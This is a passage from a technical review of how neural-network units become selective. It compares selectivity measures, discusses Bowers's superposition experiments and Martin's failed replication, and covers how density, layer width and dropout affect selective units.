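| Fashion | 14 of 36 | 1,824 | 590 (32%) | 6 (under 1%) | 0 |

By the precision criterion, MNIST networks have more selective units than Fashion networks. By either B-sel criterion, there is practically no difference. (The comparison is also uneven because Martin excluded 22 of the 36 Fashion networks and none of the Iris ones.)

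The choice of measure can reverse an effect. The mean index was higher for MNIST than for Iris (0.81 vs. 0.76), but mean max-info was much lower (0.68 vs. 0.96). As the number of hidden units rose from 20 to 400, mean max-info fell from 0.90 to 0.72, while the mean index rose from 0.72 to 0.80. Depending on the measure, an experimenter could report that larger networks have less selective units or slightly more selective ones. Martin's significance tests treat units as independent observations, so his p-values are too small, but the disagreement between the measures doesn't depend on them.

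### How a threshold can create or hide an effect

Counting units above a threshold adds another problem. Suppose B-sel scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a training pressure raises the mean from 0.30 to 0.35. In a layer of 200 units, the expected counts are:

| Threshold | Without the pressure | With the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

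The same small shift can look like a moderate increase, a near-tripling or no effect, depending on the threshold. If localist units were a separate kind, selectivity scores should form two clusters, and a threshold between them would be reasonable. Martin saw no such clusters at the thresholds that earlier papers had used.

The measure can also produce a null result. If nearly every unit in both conditions is at the floor of B-sel, the pressure may have made units more selective without making any class fully separable. Vankov and Bowers's null result on the statistics of the training data may have this problem.

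The test set can also make conditions differ in measured selectivity. B-sel depends only on the lowest member and the highest non-member, so adding test items can lower a unit's score but never raise it. A condition with more test images will therefore seem less selective. The range of precision depends on the number of items per class and the number of classes. If a class has 50 test items, precision over the top 60 can't exceed 50/60 = 0.83, whereas with 1,000 items per class many units reach the maximum of 1. With equal classes, the minimum is about 0.33 for three classes and 0.1 for ten.

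Gale et al. and Martin both measured selectivity only on items that the network classified correctly. This makes sense for studying how a network succeeds, but it can bias a comparison between conditions. If one condition makes the task harder, its networks misclassify more test items, and the items left to measure are probably the easy ones.

### Newer measures

Some recent measures are meant to fix the index. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) multiplies the index by the share of class members that activate the unit. The score in the worked example falls from 0.82 to 0.82 × 1/4 = 0.20, which seems about right. But the unit that gives 0.9 for A and 0.8 for everything else still scores 0.06.

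The Receptor Selectivity Index in *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) divides the difference between the highest and lowest class means by the highest. This makes the original problem worse, because a unit that is inactive for just one class gets a perfect score of 1.0, as the worked example does.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) bases its measure on the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which depends only on the ranks of the activations. Divided by the number of pairs, U is the probability that a random member of A activates the unit more than a random non-member, with ties counting half. In the worked example, this probability is 0.61, and chance level is 0.5. Using ranks removes the influence of extreme activations but discards how far apart the activations are.

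Other measures need no class labels, so researchers can also use them to study selectivity for features. The MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second network to measure how similar pairs of images are, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. When people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the two sets' scores were far apart and 56%, barely above chance, when they were close.

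However, the choice of second network can change the result. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that scores were consistently highest with a network that rates most pairs of images as fairly similar and lowest with one that doesn't. Their alternative takes the images that activate a unit, finds which other units each image activates, and measures how much those sets overlap. This removes the second network but makes a unit's score depend on the rest of its layer. A training condition that made the whole layer more or less sparse could change the score without changing what the unit responds to.

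Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the measures themselves. They took units with a known best concept and either deleted half of the concept's labels at random or added random labels until there were twice as many. Both changes make the concept a worse description of the unit, so a sound measure should fall. Of 18 measures, only five reliably did so in both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The difference in mean activation, which is the numerator of the class selectivity index, fell for only 60% of units after the deletions. The share of top-activating inputs that show the concept, which is precision in the sense used here, never fell when they added labels. (They call it recall, because they treat the unit's activity as the thing to predict.)

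Most failures occurred with rare concepts. This affects experiments that vary the number of classes, because going from 10 classes to 100 makes each class ten times rarer, which makes some measures less discriminating. Correlation is a useful additional measure here, and it gives the worked example a modest 0.33.

Training that targets one measure of selectivity may exploit that measure's weaknesses. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) added a term to the loss to raise or lower the selectivity index. Precision usually moved in the same direction, but less consistently in one of the networks when the term strongly favored a higher index. The paper suggests that this network could raise the index by making activations sparse, which doesn't necessarily raise precision.

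### What a study should report

A study should show the full distribution of scores in each condition, with each seed shown separately, rather than only a mean or a count above a threshold. If it uses a threshold, it should show how the result changes as the threshold changes.

A study should also report several measures that fail in different ways. B-sel and max-info make a good pair because B-sel distinguishes among the most selective units and max-info distinguishes among the rest. Hit rates and false alarms at a stated threshold would show what a high score means in practice. If the study examines particular units, it should check whether another measure picks out the same ones. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), two ways of choosing neurons from the same data produced sets that shared only 5% to 19% of their combined members.

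Jitterplots are the best check on all these numbers, but nobody can inspect thousands of them. Martin chose nine units to illustrate cases where the measures disagreed. An experiment that compares conditions should instead choose units by a fixed rule, such as the top, middle and bottom unit of each network, so that the examples don't favour one condition.

Finally, the study should report the number of classes, the number of test items per class, whether the network saw those items in training, whether the analysis excluded errors, and whether it rescaled activations. B-sel is on the same scale as the activations, so comparing units that have no upper limit requires rescaling their activations to between 0 and 1, but one extreme activation then shrinks the gap for every class. The study should also state how it treated units that never activate. Martin removed them before averaging, which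 can raise the average selectivity if a training condition produces many such units, even though the remaining units haven't changed.

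## Does holding several items at once produce selective units?

The main evidence that holding several items at once produces selective units comes from a recurrent network trained to recall short lists of words. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis adapted an earlier model of short-term memory by Botvinick and Plaut. The network receives a list one word at a time. After the last word, it has to switch on the output units for all the words together, regardless of their order. By the end of a list, its single hidden layer of 200 units therefore has to represent every word in it.

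### The free-recall experiment

Each word has three letters, with ten possible letters for each position (a few of the "letters" are pairs such as ea and oo). From the 1,000 possible words, the researchers chose a vocabulary of 30 for some networks and 300 for others. Each network trained on lists of a single length (1, 3, 5 or 7 words). The one-word lists serve as the control, because a single word has nothing to blend with.

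With the small vocabulary, the researchers also varied how much the inputs for different words overlap. In the simplest coding, each word has its own input unit. In another, each letter has its own input unit, so a word switches on three. In the coding with the most overlap, each letter switches on three input units and each word switches on nine of the 30, so words with no letters in common can still share active inputs.

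All the networks with the small vocabulary reached 100% accuracy after a million training lists. Many had localist units (B-sel above 0.5) for single words. Networks had more of these units when lists were longer and inputs overlapped more. With lists of seven words and the most overlap, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a localist unit. Networks trained on single words typically had less than one localist unit.

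The large vocabulary has more words than the layer has units. No unit became selective for a word, but some became selective for a letter. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random list contains a particular letter.

| Words per list | Accuracy after 20 million lists | Letter units above 0.5 (average of five networks) | Chance that a list contains a given letter |
|---|---|---|---|
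| 1 | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 6 | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 28 | 41% |
| 7 | 20% | 28 | 53% |

Bowers and colleagues concluded that the number of localist codes "scales with the level of the superposition". That holds up to five words. The count may level off after that because there are only 30 letters, although some letters had more than one unit. But the networks trained on lists of seven words also got most of their answers wrong, so their units are weak evidence of how a network copes with a heavy load. The small vocabulary gives a cleaner comparison, since those networks had the same number of weight updates and the same perfect accuracy. (They didn't see the same number of words, since a million lists of seven contain seven million.)

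The 28 letter units also aren't enough by themselves to recall every list correctly. The lists "ban, cop" and "bap, con" contain the same six letters, so a network that stored only letters couldn't tell them apart. This is the same problem as Rosenblatt's square and triangle. To recall such lists correctly, a network must also store something about which letters belong together.

### Crossing lists with vocabulary size

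If co-active items cause selective units, networks that learn the same words one at a time shouldn't develop them. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested this with a factorial design in which networks learned either single words or lists, with a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words. The hidden layer again had 200 units, but the task was now serial recall, which requires reproducing the words in order, and the output layer had one unit per letter instead of one per word. The list networks practised lists of one to nine words in rotation.

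The researchers then recorded every hidden unit's response to all 1,000 possible words, one at a time. They ran each condition five times. The table shows the average number of units with a B-sel above 0.5 for a letter.

| | 30 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0 | 0 |
| Lists of 1 to 9 words | 0 | 12.4 (SD 2.61) |

With a cut-off of 0.1, the average in the bottom right cell is 23.8 (SD 3.35). The network that the researchers describe in detail had 33 such units, well above average. One of its units was almost off for every word without a K and almost fully on for every word with one, including words that were not in its training data. The differences between the four conditions are much larger than the variation between seeds, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

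Neither lists nor a large vocabulary had any effect without the other. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a network with 30 words can manage with distributed codes. When a blend of patterns could have come from several combinations of words, the network can favour the combination that its training makes most likely. With 300 words, they suggest, too many familiar combinations fit the same blend for this bias to work, so the network learns selective units instead.

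Recall of unfamiliar words supports this explanation. The networks trained on lists from the small vocabulary almost always failed on words outside it, as expected if they were biased towards familiar words. But networks that learned the same 30 words one at a time got 59% of new words right when they first mastered the training words, and 81% after more training. The small number of training words therefore can't fully explain the failure. With the large vocabulary, the list networks recalled new words almost as well as familiar ones.

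The results for the small vocabulary are hard to reconcile with the 2014 experiment, in which lists drawn from 30 words produced many units selective for words. In the 2015 experiment, such lists produced no units selective for words or letters, even though the networks recalled six-word lists correctly about half the time. One possible reason is the output layer, which had a unit for each word in 2014 but units only for letters in 2015. The output layer can't be the only influence on what units become selective for, because the large vocabulary produced letter-selective units with both kinds of output. The 2015 result still shows that having to hold several items isn't enough to produce selective units, even in this group's own networks.

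Bowers and colleagues also used their explanation to predict results for earlier models of serial recall. They retrained a model by Botvinick and Plaut that had learned 999 syllables in lists of up to three. Of its 75 hidden units, 18 scored above 0.5. A model trained on 500 syllables had 12 such units out of 200. Two models that had learned lists from small sets of letters had no units above 0.5.

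This evidence is useful because the models differed in several settings, some of which other researchers had chosen. But all the models learned lists, so the comparison tests the effect of vocabulary size rather than of holding several items at once. The small vocabularies were also made up of single letters, while the large ones were made up of syllables that shared letters. Units for letters may form because the same parts recur across items, which would be a separate pressure from vocabulary size.

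### What the unequal training allows

In the serial-recall experiment, the list networks trained far longer than the single-word networks. The list networks trained until they recalled six familiar words with 50% accuracy, which took 3 million lists with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one. The single-word networks reached 100% accuracy after 20,000 and 30,000 words, and the researchers then extended their training to only one million words. The lists rotated through lengths of one to nine words, so they averaged five words each. The large-vocabulary list networks, the only ones that developed selective units, had therefore processed about 75 million words, or 75 times as many as the single-word networks.

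Long training could raise B-sel by itself. These hidden units use a sigmoid, which keeps activations between 0 and 1. If weights keep growing after a network has learned the task, activations move towards those extremes. A unit that responded slightly more to words with a K than to words without one would then show a much larger difference.

Bowers and colleagues added a control for this problem. They trained networks on single words from the large vocabulary, but with only 100, 50, 25 or 10 hidden units, which makes the task harder without making any words active at the same time. The 10-unit network needed 10 million trials to reach 100% accuracy. None of these networks had a unit above 0.5. However, 10 units are too few for each of the 30 letters to have its own. The 100-unit network had enough units, but it trained on only 100,000 words.

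A better match would be a 200-unit network trained on at least 15 million single words from the large vocabulary. The 2014 experiment came close to this by training all its large-vocabulary networks for 20 million lists, and those with single-word lists developed no letter units. So the number of updates is unlikely to explain the result, although the 2014 experiment used a different task and learning rate.

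These experiments don't exclude a related explanation, that any task which stays difficult may make units in a wide layer more selective. A network that learns single words soon makes hardly any errors, so its later weight updates are tiny, while a network that still fails on long lists keeps receiving a strong error signal. Testing this would require a single-word task that stays difficult for some other reason, such as noisy inputs, with the hidden layer kept at 200 units.

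### An attempt to reproduce the result

Martin tried three times to reproduce the 2014 result. His experiments used the free-recall task with both vocabularies, all four list lengths and the input coding that had produced the most selective units. He trained five networks per condition. He used Keras, a modern library, because LENS, the program Bowers's group used, was old. He also changed other settings, partly because the original ones didn't work for him.

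| | Original (2014) | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | Simple recurrent | Simple recurrent | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
| Optimiser | "Doug's Momentum" | Adam | Adam with AMSGrad | Adam |
| Initial weights | Large (−1 to 1) | Small | Large (−1 to 1) | Small |
| Lists per weight update | 1 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Hidden activations before the first word | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

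Doug's Momentum is a method specific to LENS that takes recent updates into account and limits the size of each update. Adam adjusts the step size separately for every weight. An LSTM (long short-term memory) unit has a memory cell with gates that control what it stores, discards and outputs.

No unit in the trained networks had a B-sel above 0.5. The highest B-sel for a word was 0.26 in experiment 1, 0.47 in experiment 2 and 0.097 in experiment 3. Martin therefore counted units above 0.1 for words and above 0 for letters. The table gives the average number of word units at each list position and, in brackets, the share of lists the networks recalled perfectly.

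| Vocabulary | Words per list | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 14.4 (100%) | 40.4 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| 30 | 3 | 18.7 (100%) | 43.0 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| 30 | 5 | 15.6 (100%) | 43.9 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| 30 | 7 | 21.9 (100%) | 44.9 (100%) | 0 (91%) |
| 300 | 1 | 0 (100%) | 1.4 (99%) | 0 (100%) |
| 300 | 3 | 0.1 (98%) | 2.9 (95%) | 0 (100%) |
| 300 | 5 | 0.2 (78%) | 2.4 (87%) | 0 (99%) |
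| 300 | 7 | 2.9 (29%) | 8.0 (36%) | 0 (98%) |

Letter units also depended on vocabulary size. In all three experiments, the small vocabulary produced 21 to 30 letter units per position and the large one produced almost none, whereas in 2014 letter units had appeared only with the large vocabulary. Martin found no significant effect of list length on word or letter units in any experiment, though the LSTMs had no word units to compare.

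Martin also tested whether units preferred the same word at every position in a list. Bowers's group had tested their units only on single words, which can't show how a unit responds to a word in the middle of a list. Martin presented whole lists and measured selectivity at each position. In experiment 1, with lists of three words from the small vocabulary, about 17 units were selective for a word at the first position, but only about 7 of them preferred the same word at every position. With lists of seven words, about 18 units were selective at the first position, and about 6 of them kept the same preference throughout.

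### How much the failed replication shows

Martin's results are strong evidence against the claim that networks need localist units for this task. The LSTM networks recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary perfectly, without a single word above 0.1 or a single letter above 0. In the same condition, the networks from 2014 had reached about 20% with 28 letter units. (The LSTMs did slightly worse on seven-word lists from the small vocabulary, because two of the five networks stopped training very early.)

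Martin measured only the output of each LSTM unit. An LSTM stores information in its memory cells, and a gate can keep that information out of the output until the end of the list, so the cells could be more selective than the outputs. The simple recurrent networks have no such cells, and they also matched or exceeded the original accuracy without any unit above 0.5.

Graded activations help explain how a network can hold several items at once without very selective units. Suppose item A gives two hidden units activations of 0.3 and 0.2, and item B gives them 0.2 and 0.3. Neither unit is very selective, and if both items are present, each unit's activations add up to 0.5. An output unit that takes six times the first activation minus four times the second gets 1 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 1 for both, so it detects A whether or not B is present.

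In general, if activations add up, fixed output weights can recover any combination of items as long as none of their patterns is a weighted sum of the others. That condition is easy to meet with 30 words and 200 units. With 300 words and 200 units, the full set of patterns can't meet it, although a list of seven uses only a few of them at a time. Recovery is harder in real networks than in this example, because sigmoid units don't add perfectly and noise can obscure small differences between patterns. Still, the superposition catastrophe is much less of a threat to graded units than to Rosenblatt's units, which are either on or off.

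Martin's null result for list length is weaker evidence because he seems to have pooled the two vocabularies in each test, which would give ten networks per list length. He used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the networks by their number of selective units and compares the average rank for each list length. With pooling, every list length would have five networks with many word units and five with few, and this difference between vocabularies would make an effect of list length hard to detect.

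Suppose, as a worst case, that within the large vocabulary every network trained on longer lists had more selective units than every network trained on shorter ones, but that list length made no difference within the small vocabulary. A test on the large vocabulary alone would give a p-value of about 0.0005, while the pooled test would give about 0.5. Even if the networks separated this completely within both vocabularies, the pooled p-value would fall only to about 0.03.

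The averages in the table lean in the direction Bowers predicted. In both experiments with simple recurrent units, seven-word lists produced the most word units with either vocabulary. With the large vocabulary in experiment 2, the average rises from 1.4 to 8.0. This could be noise, and the numbers are much smaller than those from 2014. Networks with the longest lists were also the least accurate and among the longest trained. Still, the lack of a significant effect in these tests doesn't mean that list length has no effect.

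The comparison between vocabularies has a different problem, because the threshold of 0.1 is much easier to pass with 30 words than with 300. If a unit's activations for the words were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the highest would exceed the second highest by more than 0.1 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, with 30 words and practically zero with 300. Martin also counts units whose lowest activation stands apart, so about 17 of 200 random units would count as word units with the small vocabulary. His networks in experiment 1 had 14 to 22. Real activations aren't random in this way, but Martin himself discusses chance as a partial explanation, and his untrained networks had similar counts.

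So his finding that a larger vocabulary reduces selectivity may largely reflect how selectivity is measured. The original result is harder to explain this way, because with 300 words, random activations would almost never produce letter units scoring above 0.5. The activations for all 30 words containing the letter would have to be well separated from those for the other 270.

The reason the original settings failed also remains unclear. Martin tried Doug's Momentum with five learning rates, with and without the original starting activations of 0.5, but only on seven-word lists from the large vocabulary. All ten networks scored zero. The longest run lasted 10,000 epochs. If an epoch was 100 lists, as in the rest of experiment 2, that is one million lists, a twentieth of the training Bowers's group needed to reach 20% accuracy in that condition. Some of these networks might have learned the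 task with more training.

Applying the original settings to the small vocabulary would have been more informative, because the original networks reached 100% on it after one million lists. Vankov, who ran the 2014 simulations, told Martin that the findings might depend on the optimiser and the initial weights. Experiment 2 used the original range of initial weights and produced higher scores than experiment 1, but it also changed the optimiser and the number of lists per update.

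Martin's experiments don't directly test the serial-recall result from 2015. That study used letter outputs, lists of varying length and a low learning rate without momentum, and Martin didn't repeat its comparison of lists with single words. The results suggest that holding several items can produce highly selective units under some training conditions, but not reliably. Bowers's group found a large effect on two tasks, with several seeds. When the software, the optimiser and the starting state changed, the highly selective units disappeared, even though the networks performed at least as well. A pressure whose effect depends so much on these settings can't be a general explanation for selective units in networks.

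The earlier studies of recurrent networks trained on text that Martin reviews also can't show whether memory load caused the selective units they found, because they didn't vary the number of items in memory. Some of these units track information over long stretches, such as whether a quotation is still open, which fits the idea that memory load matters. But others respond to spaces, to the end of a familiar word, or to word beginnings that come before certain suffixes (such as "inform" before "-ation"), none of which a network has to hold for long.

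### How the density of features affects units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a simpler case without memory. Their networks had to compress a set of features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct them. Each feature was 0 with probability S, which they called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The density, 1 − S, therefore sets how many features are active at once, which is n(1 − S) on average for n features. With ten features, one is active on average at a density of 0.1, and all ten are always active at a density of 1.

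The basic network calculates

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x holds the features, h the hidden activations and x′ the reconstruction. W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a constant for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss adds up the squared errors, with larger weights for more important features.

A network with two features and one hidden dimension shows why density matters. The network can use the dimension for one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. Suppose, for simplicity, that each feature is either 0 or 1, that each is present with probability p independently of the other, and that b is zero. If the network ignores a feature, it makes an error of 1 whenever that feature is present, so the average loss is p. If it stores both,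 it makes errors only when both are present, because they cancel out and it misses both, so the average loss is 2p². Storing both is therefore better when p is below one half.

Elhage and colleagues found a similar sudden switch in trained networks, at a point that also depended on the second feature's importance. In this first model, however, rotating the hidden activations and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change what the network does, so its individual units have no special status. To study units, the researchers added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units.

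At high density, each unit represented one feature. As the features became sparser, units began to represent two features and then more. At some densities, both kinds of unit occurred in the same network. So more co-active features led to more selective units, which is the direction that Bowers predicted. (The word "sparsity" is easy to misread here. It describes how rarely features occur in the data, and sparse data made the units less selective.)

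The underlying problem is also the one Bowers described, since features interfere only when they are active together. But the toy networks avoid it partly by discarding information. When features are dense, five units represent the five most important features and mostly leave out the other five. A network that has to recall every word would make mistakes if it did this, so the result doesn't show that heavy load produces selective units when the network must keep everything.

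The toy model also suggests comparing the conditions of the free-recall experiment by density, the chance that a given item is present. Going from one word per list to seven raises the density of words from 3% to 23% with the small vocabulary, but only from 0.3% to 2.3% with the large one. If density matters, word units should be more common with the small vocabulary and long lists, which is where Bowers's group found them. Letters are much denser than words. Their density rises from 10% to 53% with the large vocabulary, and letter units appeared there as lists got longer. But the figures for letters are nearly the same with the small vocabulary, where no letter units appeared, so density can't explain the whole pattern.

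Changing density or list length confounds two things: how often each item occurs and how many items occur together. With a vocabulary of 30 words, a given word is in 1 out of 30 lists when lists have one word, and in 7 out of 30 when they have seven. Elhage and colleagues partly separated the two by making features in a group always active or inactive together, which leaves the frequency of each feature unchanged. The networks tended to represent these features at right angles to each other, so that they didn't interfere. If there wasn't enough room, the networks placed them close together or merged them. This method isolates the effect of co-activity better than changing density does, although the results concern directions in the basic network rather than single units. A memory experiment could similarly fix list length and vary which words appear together.

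There are other reasons for caution about the unit results. For each density, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. They report that typical networks were often similar, but a count over all 1,000 would better show what training usually produces. The model also gains nothing from the ReLU in its hidden layer. If the hidden units have adjustable constants, training makes these positive so that the units behave as if there were no ReLU. Elhage and colleagues doubt how far the details apply to real networks.

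Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual account of feature superposition is incomplete because it rests mostly on sparse, uncorrelated features. They test that account on realistic data in a controlled setting called Bag-of-Words Superposition. This matters for co-active items because the words in the recall experiments occurred together at random, unlike words in real text.

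*Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* comes closer to Bowers's question. It treats memory as an additional pressure on a network's capacity and studies recurrent networks that must reproduce a sequence after a delay. Its theory describes how storage in networks with linear recurrence depends on the data, the task's demands and the number of dimensions. The main insights also held in nonlinear networks. But the geometry of stored features can change without any unit becoming more selective, so a direct test of Bowers's claim would also need B-sel scores at each memory load.

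## Do the number of classes and the width of the layer matter?

The recall networks in Bowers's experiments had 200 hidden units whether they learned 30 words or 300. With the larger vocabulary, a network had more words to tell apart but also fewer units per word (0.67 instead of 6.7), and either change could have affected which units became selective. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to vary the width of the layer (its number of units) as well as the number of words or classes.

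Widening a layer could raise or lower selectivity. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) both argue that a shortage of units forces features to share them, in which case wider layers should have more selective units. But a small layer might instead force each unit to take on a clear role, while in a wide layer hundreds of weakly informative units can give the right answer together. Wider layers would then have fewer selective units.

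### Ten classes in layers of different widths

Gale, Martin and Bowers tested width directly in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018). They generated 500-bit inputs in ten classes. Each class has its own block of 50 bits, which are always 1 for its members. The other 450 bits are random, and in the standard version a third of them are 1. This gives the network a short cut, because a hidden unit that adds up one class's block gets 50 for members of that class and about 17 for all other inputs.

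The standard training set had 50 inputs per class. The network had 50 output units and had to produce a pattern with 25 of them on, rather than having one output unit per class. The researchers trained at least ten networks for each setting, and all reached 100% accuracy. They counted a hidden unit as a local code if its B-sel was above 0.05, whether it was selectively on or off.

Local codes usually made up between 0% and 10% of the layer. Their number rose with width up to 1,000 hidden units and then fell, but their share of the layer peaked at 500 units. Whether selectivity increased between those two widths therefore depends on which measure is used. Gale, Martin and Bowers suggest that layers wider than 1,000 units have so much spare capacity that they don't need local codes.

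The exact position of the peak is uncertain. In a related experiment, the researchers switched a random share P of each block to 0. The number of local codes fell roughly as 20.6 − 30.7√P with 500 units and 19.7 − 32.3√P with 1,000, reaching zero near P = 0.4. At P = 0, these curves differ by less than one local code, well below the standard deviation of about 4.6 between identically trained networks.

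The peak also moved when the number of classes stayed the same. It shifted to narrower layers with 1,000 training inputs instead of 500, and to 2,000 units when only one in nine of the random bits was 1. So the number of units per class can't alone determine where the peak falls.

Training time may also have contributed. Every network trained for 45,000 passes through the data. ReLU units produced slightly more local codes than sigmoid units, and the number peaked at a smaller width. The researchers attribute this to faster learning. They state that the number of local codes stopped changing once a network reached 100% accuracy, but also that more emerge with longer training. If longer training does produce more, part of the effect of width could come from how quickly layers of different widths learn.

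### The output code and dropout

Most classifiers use a one-hot output code, in which each class has its own output unit. Gale, Martin and Bowers had avoided this code in case it induced local codes in the hidden layer. When they tried it, it instead left very few. They suggest that a network needs only a few local codes and doesn't have to create them in the hidden layer if the output layer already has some. However, the switch also reduced the output layer from 50 units to ten, so the type of code may not be the only cause.

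They inferred that local codes are unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier. Martin's four-layer networks with one-hot outputs don't support this, since mean B-sel rose from 0.03 in the first hidden layer to 0.10 in the last.

Dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, had the largest effect in the study.

| Share of units dropped | Networks | Mean local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
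|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

With this many networks, even the dip at 20% is about six standard errors, so it isn't seed noise. Dropout of 20% to 50%, the usual range, changed the count by only about two in either direction. The large increase occurred only at rates that people seldom use because they slow training.

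The researchers explain the increase as protection against noise. If 20% of units drop out, a fully distributed code always loses about 20% of its information, while a local code has an 80% chance of surviving intact and a 20% chance of being lost completely. Duplicate units for the same class reduce the risk of complete loss, and 74 local codes for ten classes means about seven per class. Dropout also makes the layer temporarily narrower, but this can't explain the result. A 500-unit layer with 90% dropout has about 50 units working at any step. Layers that narrow should have fewer local codes than the standard network, but this one had four times as many.

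### A comparison with a changing mix of tasks

Whether larger networks had more selective units depended on which of Martin's measures was used. The table gives the means for all four sizes. Each size started with 27 networks across the Iris, MNIST and Fashion tasks.

| Hidden units | Networks kept | Of these, Iris | Mean epochs | B-sel | Index | Precision | Max-info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
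| 20 | 14 | 9 | 180 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 17 | 9 | 139 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 24 | 9 | 57 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 23 | 9 | 47 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Only part of the fall in max-info can be evidence that larger networks have less selective units, because the mix of tasks also changes from row to row. Small networks often failed on MNIST and Fashion, and Martin excluded those that did, so Iris networks make up 64% of the networks at the smallest size and 39% at the largest. Iris networks had a mean max-info of 0.96, compared with about 0.65 for the other two tasks together. Even if size had no effect, this change in the mix would lower the mean from about 0.85 to 0.77, a little under half of the fall in the table.

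The smallest networks also trained for almost four times as many epochs as the largest. A third of the designs split their units over four layers, so "400 units" sometimes means four layers of 100. Comparing sizes within each task, using only designs with one hidden layer, would be more informative than comparing the pooled averages.

### Equal loss with different units

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, kept the number of things to represent at 512 and varied the width. Each of the 512 features is present with probability 1/64, so about eight are present at a time. A fixed random projection squeezes them into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer has to recover the strength of every feature. To score a hidden unit, the researchers presented each feature alone at full strength and calculated

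r = activation for the feature that activates the unit most / sum of its activations for all features

They called a unit monosemantic if r was above 0.999, which means that practically only one feature activates it.

Wider layers had more monosemantic units, but the share of units that were monosemantic peaked at one unit per feature. In the experiment by Gale, Martin and Bowers, the share peaked at 50 units per class. This difference is a reason not to expect one critical ratio, although the two studies differ in almost every other way and ten classes may involve many more than ten features.

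These networks differed in batch size as well as width. To make full use of their hardware, Jermyn and colleagues set the batch size, the number of examples per weight update, to 2²³ divided by the width. A layer of 128 units therefore averaged its gradient over 65,536 examples and a layer of 1,024 units over 8,192, which made the wider layer's updates noisier. The researchers also suspect that the share of monosemantic units would have kept rising in the widest layers with more training.

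The starting biases mattered a great deal. A bias is a constant added to a unit's input. A negative bias acts as a threshold, so the unit responds to a strong signal from one feature but not to faint traces of others. The researchers started some networks with biases near −1, so low that no unit responded and the networks could not learn. They then made the biases decay gradually toward zero until units began to respond, and turned the decay off for the second half of training.

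Networks that started this way had many more monosemantic units, even in layers with fewer units than features. So a shortage of units doesn't force every unit to mix features. Compared with the other networks, those with more monosemantic units had no detectably higher loss with 16 to 128 units, slightly higher loss with 256 to 512, and slightly lower loss above 512.

The learning rate had a similar effect. With 1,024 units and ordinary starting biases, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but their hidden units were very different. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit and another five had two. At low rates, many units responded to most of the features.

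This is possible because the loss depends only on the outputs, and many settings of the weights produce equally good outputs. For a given task and width, the path of training then determines how selective the units are. Matching networks of different widths on loss, one of the stopping rules discussed earlier, therefore doesn't make them comparable in other respects. A wider layer may have more selective units because it has more room, or because the same learning rate leads it to a different solution. On a second task, however, which was to recover the absolute values of features, networks with more monosemantic units had lower loss.

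Even the most monosemantic networks kept some mixed units. Their number was close to the size of the input, at 33, 65 and 130 for inputs of 32, 64 and 128 numbers. These units slightly increased every output in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature, which doesn't require separate units for separate features.

Jermyn and colleagues also varied how many features were present at once, and their result complicates the case that co-active items promote selective units. Monosemantic units were most common with about 16 features present and had almost disappeared by 128. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, denser features led to more dedicated units. Those networks could leave some features out, whereas in Jermyn and colleagues' experiment a fixed projection mixed all the features before the network received them.

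### Sharing by accident

Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found that units can come to represent several features even when a layer has enough units for all of them, so mixed units in a wide layer don't show that it has too few. By chance, the random starting weights can link two features to the same unit, and training then strengthens the overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore treats a mixed response as insufficient to identify its cause.

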